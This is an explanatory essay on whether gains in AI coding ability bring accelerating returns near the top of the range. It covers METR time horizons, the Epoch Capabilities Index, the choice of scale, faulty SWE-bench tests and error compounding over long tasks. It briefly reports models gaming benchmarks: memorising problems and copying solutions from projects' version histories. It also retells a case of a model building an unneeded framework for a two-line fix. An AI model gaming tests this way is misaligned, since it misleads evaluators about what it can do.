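# Whether gains in AI coding capability bring more than proportional returns near the top of the range

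## Coding agents and how their ability is scored

AI models write a growing share of new software, and each generation scores higher than the last on tests of that work. Forecasters disagree about what the next improvement is worth. Suppose one model solves 50% of a fixed set of programming tasks and its successor solves 55%. Later, another model solves 90% and its successor solves 95%. Both gains are five percentage points, but the second may be worth as much as the first or far more.

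The two gains are equal when measured by the number of finished tasks. A manager who has to check every piece of work, because she cannot tell beforehand which pieces are wrong, may value the second gain more, since it cut her failures in half, from 10 to 5, while the first cut them by a tenth, from 50 to 45. A manager whose engineers already spend most of the week talking to customers may hardly notice the second gain. The linear baseline is the assumption that equal steps in capability add equal value. Under accelerating returns, each equal step adds more value than the one before, so the curve of value against capability bends upwards. Under diminishing returns, each step adds less, and the curve flattens. Capability here means how well a model does software engineering work, as scored on a stated scale. Value means what the work is worth to its users, in a stated unit such as hours saved,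 software released or revenue.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model combined with a harness (some researchers say "scaffold"). The model only takes in and produces text, and the harness is software that connects that text to a computer. Suppose a user reports that an online shop charges the wrong postage to Norway. The harness gives the model the report and a list of actions it can request: search the files, open one, change some lines, or run a command. The model outputs a request to search for "postage". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model produces its next request from everything so far. Over a few dozen turns, the agent edits some lines, runs the project's tests, edits again after a failure and reruns the tests. The loop stops when the model outputs a message that the task is done, or when the agent reaches a limit on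 steps or spending. Long jobs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness also has to trim or summarise earlier turns.

Programmers call each of those requests a tool call. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a small test that the news site VentureBeat ran on its own software, a program of about 8,400 lines that processes survey responses. The testers planted five kinds of fault and gave four models the same five bug reports, with three attempts at each and at most 70 tool calls per attempt. Claude Fable 5.2, the top model of the AI company Anthropic, passed 10 of its 15 attempts at a total cost of about $89. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9 for about $29, and passed 10 when the testers raised the limit to 100 calls. All four models fixed the fault whose cause was right next to its symptom, but none fixed the one in which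 two faults masked each other. Fifteen attempts per model are far too few to rank two models with such close scores, but the rerun is weak evidence that a score depends on the harness and budget as well as the model.

### Passing the tests and writing good code

A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the software on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected answer. Developers rerun the suite after every change, largely to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before. On a shared project, a change normally arrives as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that the maintainers read and then merge or reject. During this code review, they look for mistakes that the tests missed and ask whether the next person will be able to understand the code and change it safely.

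Tests give almost no information on that last point. In the postage example, the shop's code might already have one function that looks up the rate for each country. An agent could correct that function, or it could write a second lookup table inside the checkout page with the right figure for Norway. Either way, the customer pays the right amount and every test passes. But the second table means the shop keeps its rates in two places. If rates rise and a developer updates only one of them, the order confirmation and the checkout will show different prices. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for past shortcuts in a codebase that make later changes slower or riskier. The problems appear months later, often in somebody else's work, so a test run on the day of the change cannot detect them.

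Code that passes a benchmark's tests is often not acceptable to a project's maintainers. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), maintainers rejected half of the pull requests that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. They rejected them for poor code quality and for breaking the project's conventions.

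### Three kinds of score

The simplest score for a coding agent is the percentage of tasks it solves on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of automatically checked tasks. On the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% in late 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.5%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%, and Fable 5.1, the model it replaced, at 56.3%. These figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, which does not identify who ran the tests. They don't include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A percentage is easy to understand, but it depends on which tasks are in the benchmark, and faulty tasks can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

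The time horizon puts human working time in place of the percentage. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. If h is the 50% horizon, the fitted chance of success on a task of length t is

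P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve at a higher point, so it is always shorter: with β = 1 it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, which is typically several times less. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, even though the whole set takes much longer. The hired professionals were new to the code, so a two-hour task is one that takes a contractor or new hire two hours; someone who knows the project would be quicker. An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours METR found that it always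 succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest.

GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. An evaluator needs tasks long enough to make a model fail in order to find the length at which it fails half the time, and any fixed set of tasks will be too easy for a strong enough model. The frontier measurement on those tasks is therefore 16 hours or more, with no reliable upper bound. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart that November. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according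 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Individual time horizon estimates call for some caution even within the reliable range. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans through METR's calculation. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are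 tenfold gains.

The third score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, with its own difficulty and steepness, and estimates the curves and the models' abilities together, so that success on a harder benchmark is stronger evidence of ability. A model needs results from at least four benchmarks to receive a score. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but Epoch warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. For instance, when the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

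Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 when it came out in September 2026, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. On the version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led with 167 and Astra scored 164. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on the general index, so 166 is a lower bound for the frontier at the end of the year.

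### What "the top of the range" can mean

The "top" of the capability range can mean three different things. One is a benchmark's ceiling, which is 100% or slightly lower. This ceiling depends on which tasks the benchmark includes, so a model can reach it while many harder tasks remain untested. Scores also become less informative near the ceiling. Epoch notes that near 0% and 100%, models with a wide range of ECI values get almost the same benchmark score. The ECI and the time horizon have no such ceiling, but at high enough values they can no longer be measured reliably.

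None of the three scores marks the level of the best human engineers. METR compares models with competent outsiders, which is a lower bar than an excellent engineer on her own project. First place on an index only ranks a model against other models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two ECI leaders, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch's work is research, so this is only indirect evidence about software engineering, but it shows that a model can lead an index and still fall short of a good employee.

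Another threshold is the point where no human is needed. Reaching it depends on the whole job, including choosing what to build and deciding to trust the result. A model's code could be better than any person's and still need a person's approval, while a mediocre model might run a narrow chore unattended. AI Futures, a forecasting group, uses a related milestone called the Automated Coder, the stage at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders.

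OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on how far the company's own agents are from full independence. In October, agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

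If agents finish a little under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on that work is a few hours at most, far below the 16 or more on METR's suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads about what AI can do. He has a good case that the horizon is shorter on real work, and METR itself provides much of the explanation. Its tasks are far cleaner than paid work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check decides. Naam also argues that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. For OpenAI, he bases that claim on the months from June to October, a short period for judging a trend.

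### Why forecasters care about the shape of the curve

Forecasting how much faster software, and AI itself, will get built requires both a capability trend and a curve that links capability to value. Extending the trend is the easy part. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) came out. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. On the linear baseline, the 14 points gained in the third year save as many working hours as the 14 gained in the first. If every 14 points instead double the total hours saved, the third year's gain is four times the first year's, even though the index rises at the same rate.

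Gains in coding capability matter more to AI companies because a model that speeds up their work brings the next model sooner. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked for this feedback loop from inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in charge. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, so a very large reported speed-up for individuals may bring a much smaller one for the company. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's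 interpretation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that AI Futures, the researcher Paul Christiano and others still revised their forecasts in response to the assessment. Thezvi adds that small changes in an assumed rate of acceleration can shift the predicted dates dramatically.

The measured trend may not hold across all of software engineering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of a speed-up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can therefore train models on them directly. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning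 models. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Designing software well is more like that work than like a task a computer can check. A forecaster who expects the late gains to come from better design is therefore relying on an ability that existing trend lines barely measure.

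## The linear baseline and the choice of scale

The simplest way to turn a capability trend into a forecast of value is to draw a straight line between the two. Write C for a model's score on some capability scale and V for what its work is worth. The linear baseline is then

V = a + b·C

where b is the value of one extra unit of capability and a only sets the starting level. A gain of d units adds b·d whether the model started near the bottom or near the top.

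Three models equally spaced on the scale are enough to check the linear baseline. Suppose they score 140, 150 and 160, and that the weakest saves a team 10 hours a week and the strongest 30. Under the baseline, the middle model saves 20. If it saves only 14, most of the gain came between 150 and 160, and returns are accelerating. If it saves 26, returns are diminishing.

### Curves that compete with the straight line

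The simplest accelerating curve is an exponential, V = a·2^(C/k), in which value V doubles with every k units of capability C. The usual example of diminishing returns is a logarithm, in which each doubling of C adds the same amount to V.

Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, argues for something close to diminishing returns. He compares language models with airliners, which still largely resemble the Boeing 747 of the 1960s because supersonic flight cost too much for the hours it saved. He suspects that today's models are already good enough for many uses, perhaps including coding agents. He retells a case in which Claude Fable built a framework for running an app and taking screenshots, just to make a two-line fix for a display bug. He thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done better. But his examples are mostly easy jobs. They suggest that value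 levels off once a model can do a job, and they don't show how many harder jobs models still can't do.

An S-shaped curve steepens at first and then flattens. Its lower half looks like accelerating returns, so a forecaster with data only from that half can easily mistake it for an exponential and forecast too high.

The most abrupt alternative is a step, where value stays flat, jumps at some threshold and goes flat again. A programmer commenting on the forum LessWrong suggested that for each codebase, one particular model takes AI from too unreliable to be useful to sometimes useful. At the commenter's workplace it was Claude Sonnet 3.6, which could reliably write boilerplate, the repetitive code that every project needs. Earlier gains had felt small because the boilerplate still had errors, and later ones felt small because writing boilerplate better adds little value. The team still trusted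 no model with its core business logic, where a poor choice can damage data years later. The commenter also warned that such impressions can mislead, because a team facing a large framework upgrade may try every new model on it until one succeeds. After that, the team gives later models mostly easier work and sees less of what they can do.

The developer Willison (2026) described a threshold for coding as a whole. He thought GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were only incrementally better than earlier models but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up many much harder problems. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms may at first shrink as AI improves, because one human manager can do more with AI agents. Past a certain threshold in coordination, the market can tip suddenly towards a giant AI firm. The model is theoretical, so it shows only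 that a large economic change could still follow a period of fast capability gains and little economic change.

Many small steps can add up to any of the smooth curves. Suppose 700 codebases each gain one unit of value when models pass that codebase's threshold. If models pass 100 thresholds with the first 10-point gain in capability, 200 with the next and 400 with the one after that, the total accelerates, even though each codebase shows only a jump. If the order were reversed, the total would show diminishing returns. At any level of capability, the slope of the total curve is the number of thresholds there multiplied by the value of each. On this picture, the dispute about returns near the top is about how much valuable work has its threshold there. The business logic that the LessWrong commenter's team kept for itself is a plausible example of such work.

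### Four models on three scales

Whether a curve bends depends on the units along its axes. Suppose four successive models attempt the same tasks, and each fails half as often as the one before.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failure rate | Tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| B | 75% | 25% | 4 |
| C | 87.5% | 12.5% | 8 |
| D | 93.75% | 6.25% | 16 |

For a company that runs every task separately, can discard failures without loss, and measures value by the number of tasks solved, each additional percentage point in the success rate is worth one more solved task per hundred. Value therefore rises linearly with the success rate.

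Another company leaves the agent to work through a queue overnight, and the first failure blocks the queue until somebody arrives in the morning. It cares about how many tasks the agent gets through per failure, which is the reciprocal of the failure rate. If s is the share of tasks solved, its value is V = k/(1 − s). With k = 1, going from A to B adds 2 units for 25 percentage points, or 0.08 per point. Going from B to C adds 0.32 per point, and from C to D 1.28. The value of a point quadruples each time. (Jobs made of many steps behave in a similar way, since one bad step can spoil the whole job.)

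If capability is measured in tasks per failure instead, the overnight company's value becomes a straight line by construction. The company that counts solved tasks now has diminishing returns, gaining 12.5 tasks per hundred for each unit between A and B but only about 0.8 between C and D. A third scale counts how many times the failure rate has halved, which puts the four models at 1, 2, 3 and 4. On that scale, the same four models bring the same two companies different returns, diminishing for the one that counts solved tasks and accelerating for the overnight company.

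The same method can straighten any curve that always rises, by using each model's value as its capability score. Data therefore can't contradict a claim of accelerating returns to "capability" unless the claim specifies a scale.

### Why scores may only rank models

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that no existing scale measures capability correctly. If one did, the question of whether coding gains bring more than proportional returns would have a single answer.

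His argument starts from the premise that calling one gain bigger than another, or saying that a trend is accelerating, requires an interval scale, on which one extra unit is the same amount everywhere. The Celsius scale is an interval scale for temperature. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero, which the Celsius scale lacks.

He then points out that a score is two steps removed from what people care about. A maths test measures skill at answering that sort of question, which is itself only a proxy for being good at maths. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, because a ranking can be right even when both connections are loose. The size of the gap is meaningful only if both are almost exact, and nobody would conclude from those marks that the first person is 50% better at maths.

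AI benchmark scores are only loosely connected to ability because designers choose which tasks to include and how much each counts. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard maths problems. A new model that gains 20 points solves 60 more problems. It may be better at maths in general, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems all needed. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in writing a 1,000-question benchmark. Questions of equal difficulty separate models finely within a narrow range of ability, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range but leave few at each level, which makes the results noisier. The range of ability over which a score climbs steeply therefore depends partly on how difficult the designer made the questions.

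Statistics can combine many benchmarks, but the result still rests on assumptions about spacing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the method behind the ECI. It models a score as

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α its steepness and σ an S-shaped function. The choice of σ determines how many units of capability lie between a score of 27% and one of 50%. The data hardly constrain that choice. Lewis notes that the paper also tried a straight line cut off at both ends, and the two versions fitted about equally well (R² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the line). He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark, whatever its subject, has a curve of the same shape once shifted and stretched. Drop that assumption and the fit recovers only the order of the models.

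One of Lewis's footnotes applies this argument to IQ, and the same point holds for coding. Suppose some benefit rises faster and faster with IQ. The data would look the same whether being smarter has accelerating returns or the returns are linear and the IQ scale compresses large differences between people at the upper end.

Lewis concedes some limits to the objection. He accepts that people can often rank gaps as well as positions. For example, the difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than that between Iceland and the United States. He also accepts that capability is closer to linear in ECI than in, say, ECI raised to the 250th power, but he denies that it is close enough for arithmetic on the gaps. Some evidence supports him. In the Rosetta Stone fit, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4,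 although many people had found the later jump less impressive. The paper suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had softened the impression, or that the data on early models were too sparse. Either explanation may be right, but in both cases people's impressions are poor support for the idea that equal ECI gains are equally impressive.

The objection about scale weakens the step-shaped view less than it weakens the smooth curves. Rescaling capability can turn a curve into a straight line, but if value jumps from 10 to 50 at some exact level of capability, it does so on every scale that keeps the models in order and has no jumps of its own. A perfectly flat stretch also stays flat. In practice, however, companies release models one at a time, so a jump between two neighbouring models could be a true step or a steep slope with no model halfway up.

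### Looking for a natural unit

One reply to Lewis is to use a scale whose units mean something outside the test, such as tasks per failure. That may be the right scale for people who have to clean up after each failure, but it depends on which tasks are in the set. If we add 5 impossible tasks to every 100 in the four-model example, tasks per failure go from 2, 4, 8 and 16 to about 1.9, 3.5, 6 and 9.3. They no longer double at each step, even though the models are the same. The importance of the last few failures also varies with the job. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where almost everything may depend on eliminating the final fraction of a percent, with scientific breakthroughs, where even a low success rate could be transformative.

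Human hours look like a better scale, since a time horizon has a true zero and meaningful ratios. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* accepts METR's horizons as a fairly natural measure, along with agents' profits and studies of how much faster people work with AI. But Lewis objects to reading the horizon as a linear measure of ability. If the horizon doubles every six months, the last seven months always add more hours than all of previous history. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so on a linear reading that update was a bigger advance than all progress up to and including Opus 4.5.

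He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, equal gains in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors. On METR's tasks, he finds that the horizon doubles with roughly every 6 percentage points of tasks solved. A steady rise in the percentage is then exponential growth in hours, and a forecaster has to say which of the two should track value. The case for hours is that employers pay for labour by the hour, but the horizon is the length of one task, and a firm may have few tasks that long. It matters less which workers' times are used to measure the hours. If better engineers would do every task in half the time, all the horizons halve and the curve keeps its shape. The shape changes only if the better engineers save a larger or smaller share of the time on long tasks than on short ones.

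Money is the natural unit for V. As Lewis says, what people will pay for an upgrade shows how much it is worth to them, but not how much more capable the new model is. Measuring V in dollars therefore leaves open how to scale capability. Revenue per ECI point, for instance, is distorted by any flaw in the spacing of ECI points. A meaningful unit also doesn't make a trend safe to extend. One reader who replied to the post and liked revenue as a measure noted that its trend, if extended, has Anthropic matching the rest of gross world product in about three years.

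*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies the elasticity of output to capability, the percentage rise in GDP for a 1% rise in capability, as the number a forecaster would most like to have. The paper reports little direct evidence on it, because AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with its measured capabilities. It also predicts that AI firms' revenue will capture only a small share of the value they create. Even with better data, estimating the elasticity would require a capability scale with a true zero, because "1% more capable" has no fixed meaning without one. The zero of the ECI is arbitrary. A rise from 150 to 165 is a gain of 10%, but if 100 is subtracted from every score, which changes nothing of substance, the same rise is a gain of 30%.

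Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, has a true zero. Researchers also use "effective compute", which counts a more efficient model as having used the calculation an older method would have needed to match it. Both measure what developers put in, and ten times the effective compute need not mean a model ten times as capable. Measuring returns against compute can also make accelerating returns look like diminishing ones. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute moves a model one step up a capability scale, and each step doubles its value. As compute goes from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000, value goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Value accelerates with each step, but it grows only as about the 0.3 power of compute, so each extra unit of compute adds less value than the one before. Someone deciding whether to pay for the next training run could therefore see diminishing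 returns where a user of the finished models sees accelerating ones. Raffel takes the payer's view when he asks at what point further scaling stops being worth its cost, citing an estimate that training costs rise about fivefold a year.

So none of these units measures capability itself. Each is a natural unit for someone: failures for the person who repairs them, hours for the employer, and compute for the developer. We can therefore sensibly ask what a gain is worth to one of these people, as long as we measure the gain in that person's unit.

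### Faulty tests at the top of a scale

Even a clearly stated scale can be misleading near its top, because a benchmark's faults matter most when few real failures are left. If 5 tasks in 100 are impossible, a model that fails 50 tasks has 45 real failures, while a model that fails 6 has one.

SWE-bench Verified shows how large the effect can be. It has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, chosen after three engineers had reviewed each candidate. The model gets a bug report and the code, but not the tests that its fix has to pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set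 of tests works only if the fix includes a function called get_annotation, which the problem description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One such task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and leaves 418 sound ones. In the six months before the audit, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, or from about 375 problems to about 405. If the leading models passed only sound problems, their real failures fell from about 43 to about 13, and the number of tasks per failure roughly tripled. On the published scores, it rose only from 4 to 5.

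Memorization could also explain these scores. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed had been trained on some of the problems or solutions, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the later leader passed 31 faulty problems from memory and the earlier one passed none, both solved about 375 sound problems and the whole gain came from recall. The published scores are therefore consistent with both a threefold improvement and no improvement. Neither extreme is likely, but the scores are too ambiguous to establish the shape of a value curve.

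The audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's samples were invalid, and warned that code could pass the tests while adding bugs the tests didn't cover.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation later in the year. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4% broken, and a panel of engineers found 34.1%. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count, a model that failed every broken task could score at most 72.6%, so the leading model must have passed at least about 56 tasks that the review counted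 as broken.

Lenient tests are one likely reason. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 tasks, found that tests often barely checked the requested feature. One task asks for registration without an email address, but its tests always supply one. The audit also found a task whose tests fail every correct solution because they predate the project's fix for its own bug. Copying is another possible reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

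An apparent plateau or surge near the ceiling may come from the tests, since strict tests lower the top scores and lenient ones raise them. Judging whether the step from 90% to 95% is especially valuable or trivial requires checking what the remaining failures are.

### Faster progress and higher returns

Calendar time is the one scale that nobody disputes, and forecasters want dates anyway. The trouble is that the growth of value over time combines two separate rates:

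value added per year = value per unit of capability × units of capability gained per year

The yearly gain from AI coding and the gain per point of capability can each rise while the other stays constant. Suppose a capability index rises by 5 points in one year and by 10 in the next, and every point saves a firm 1,000 hours. The firm's yearly gain rises from 5,000 hours to 10,000, but each point is still worth the same, so the linear baseline holds. Conversely, if the index sped up while each new point saved fewer hours, the firm's yearly gain could stay steady.

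Epoch AI tested how fast capability rises by fitting eight curves to each of four measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Epoch used each curve to predict later releases from earlier ones, adding one observation at a time to the data it fitted. On the three measures that showed a speed-up, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. Companies that release models more often can seem to be progressing faster, so Epoch repeated the analysis with values interpolated between releases and reached the same conclusions.

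The choice of scale affects this result too. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizon before fitting, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth in hours. Even if Epoch AI had found no acceleration, horizons would still have been doubling at a regular pace.

Lewis questions whether the speed-up is real. Many benchmarks added since 2024 test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at, and by his calculation these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. He admits that this is far from conclusive, because a true acceleration could produce the same pattern. Epoch's finding is still the better-supported interpretation for mathematics and programming. But Epoch's data don't include hours saved, software released or revenue, so even a proven acceleration in capability would not be evidence of accelerating returns.

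### What the question has to specify

Evidence can settle the question only if the question specifies a capability scale (including the tasks, harness and spending limit behind the scores), a unit of value, the person or firm that receives that value, and the range that counts as "near the top". The price of the model, the kind of work and the number of users should stay constant across the comparison. Otherwise, wider adoption will look like higher returns to capability. One such question is whether, between ECI 150 and 165, each 5-point gain saves the maintainers of a given set of projects more hours of review and repair than the previous 5-point gain.

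Researchers have to choose the scale before they look at the value data, because choosing it afterwards would let them produce whatever curve they like. Someone who prefers a different scale can still use the answer if they know how the two scales relate. For example, if 5 ECI points still correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, as they did when Epoch AI launched the index, then value that rises linearly with the ECI grows by a roughly fixed amount each time the horizon doubles, which means diminishing returns per additional hour of horizon.

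## How small drops in error rate lengthen the tasks a model can finish

Long jobs give the clearest reason to expect accelerating returns near the top of the range. If an error at any step can ruin a job, a model that makes errors slightly less often can finish much longer jobs. In its simplest form, the argument assumes that errors are independent, that any error ruins the job, and that a job twice as long is worth twice as much. None of these assumptions is quite right, and correcting them can weaken or strengthen the argument.

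### The step-success formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the job. It completes two steps with probability p², three with p³, and n with pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length that the model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
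|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 steps | 0.003% |
| 91% | 7.3 steps | 0.008% |
| 98% | 34 steps | 13% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the length of task a model can finish half the time. Going from 98% to 99% adds 35 steps, and going from 99% to 99.5% adds another 69. When errors are rare, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

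The last column is for a firm whose jobs all have 100 steps. A model at 91% is useless to this firm, which gets most of the value as the model improves from 98% to 99.9%. After that, the firm has little left to gain unless it also has longer jobs to hand over.

A forum post, *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks*, uses the formula to defend spending on larger models. Each further gain in one-step accuracy requires exponentially more data and computing power, but the post argues that most of the economic benefit comes from long tasks, where success improves much faster. The post at first overstated the mathematics, and the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that success on a job of k steps is a polynomial in one-step accuracy, not an exponential. The longest job a model can manage at a fixed success rate still grows faster than linearly as one-step accuracy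 rises.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) makes a similar case. For the half-success length to keep doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gain needed for each doubling shrinks from 21 points to 2. A benchmark of single steps would therefore show smaller and smaller gains while the half-success length kept doubling.

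### An experiment without planning

Sinha and colleagues also tested how well models stay accurate over many steps, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The first models tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest had almost perfect accuracy on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%, so the model's accuracy must have fallen during the run. Larger models lasted longer, even though several smaller ones were also almost perfect on the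 first step.

One cause of the decline was the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it arises because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way. Even Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with hundreds of billions of parameters, got worse as the researchers added errors, though both were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history.

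At least on this task, Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable when they reasoned before each answer, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With thinking, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

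With 0.8 in place of 0.5, the formula gives an error rate of about one in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and about one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models would score almost the same on a test of 100 single steps. The task is artificial, though, and Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

On METR's suite of longer and more varied tasks, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months later. If a model's risk of failure is the same for each minute of human work in a task, that risk fell by about four fifths between the two models.

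### Half-lives and O-rings

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this way of reading a time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats failure like radioactive decay. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

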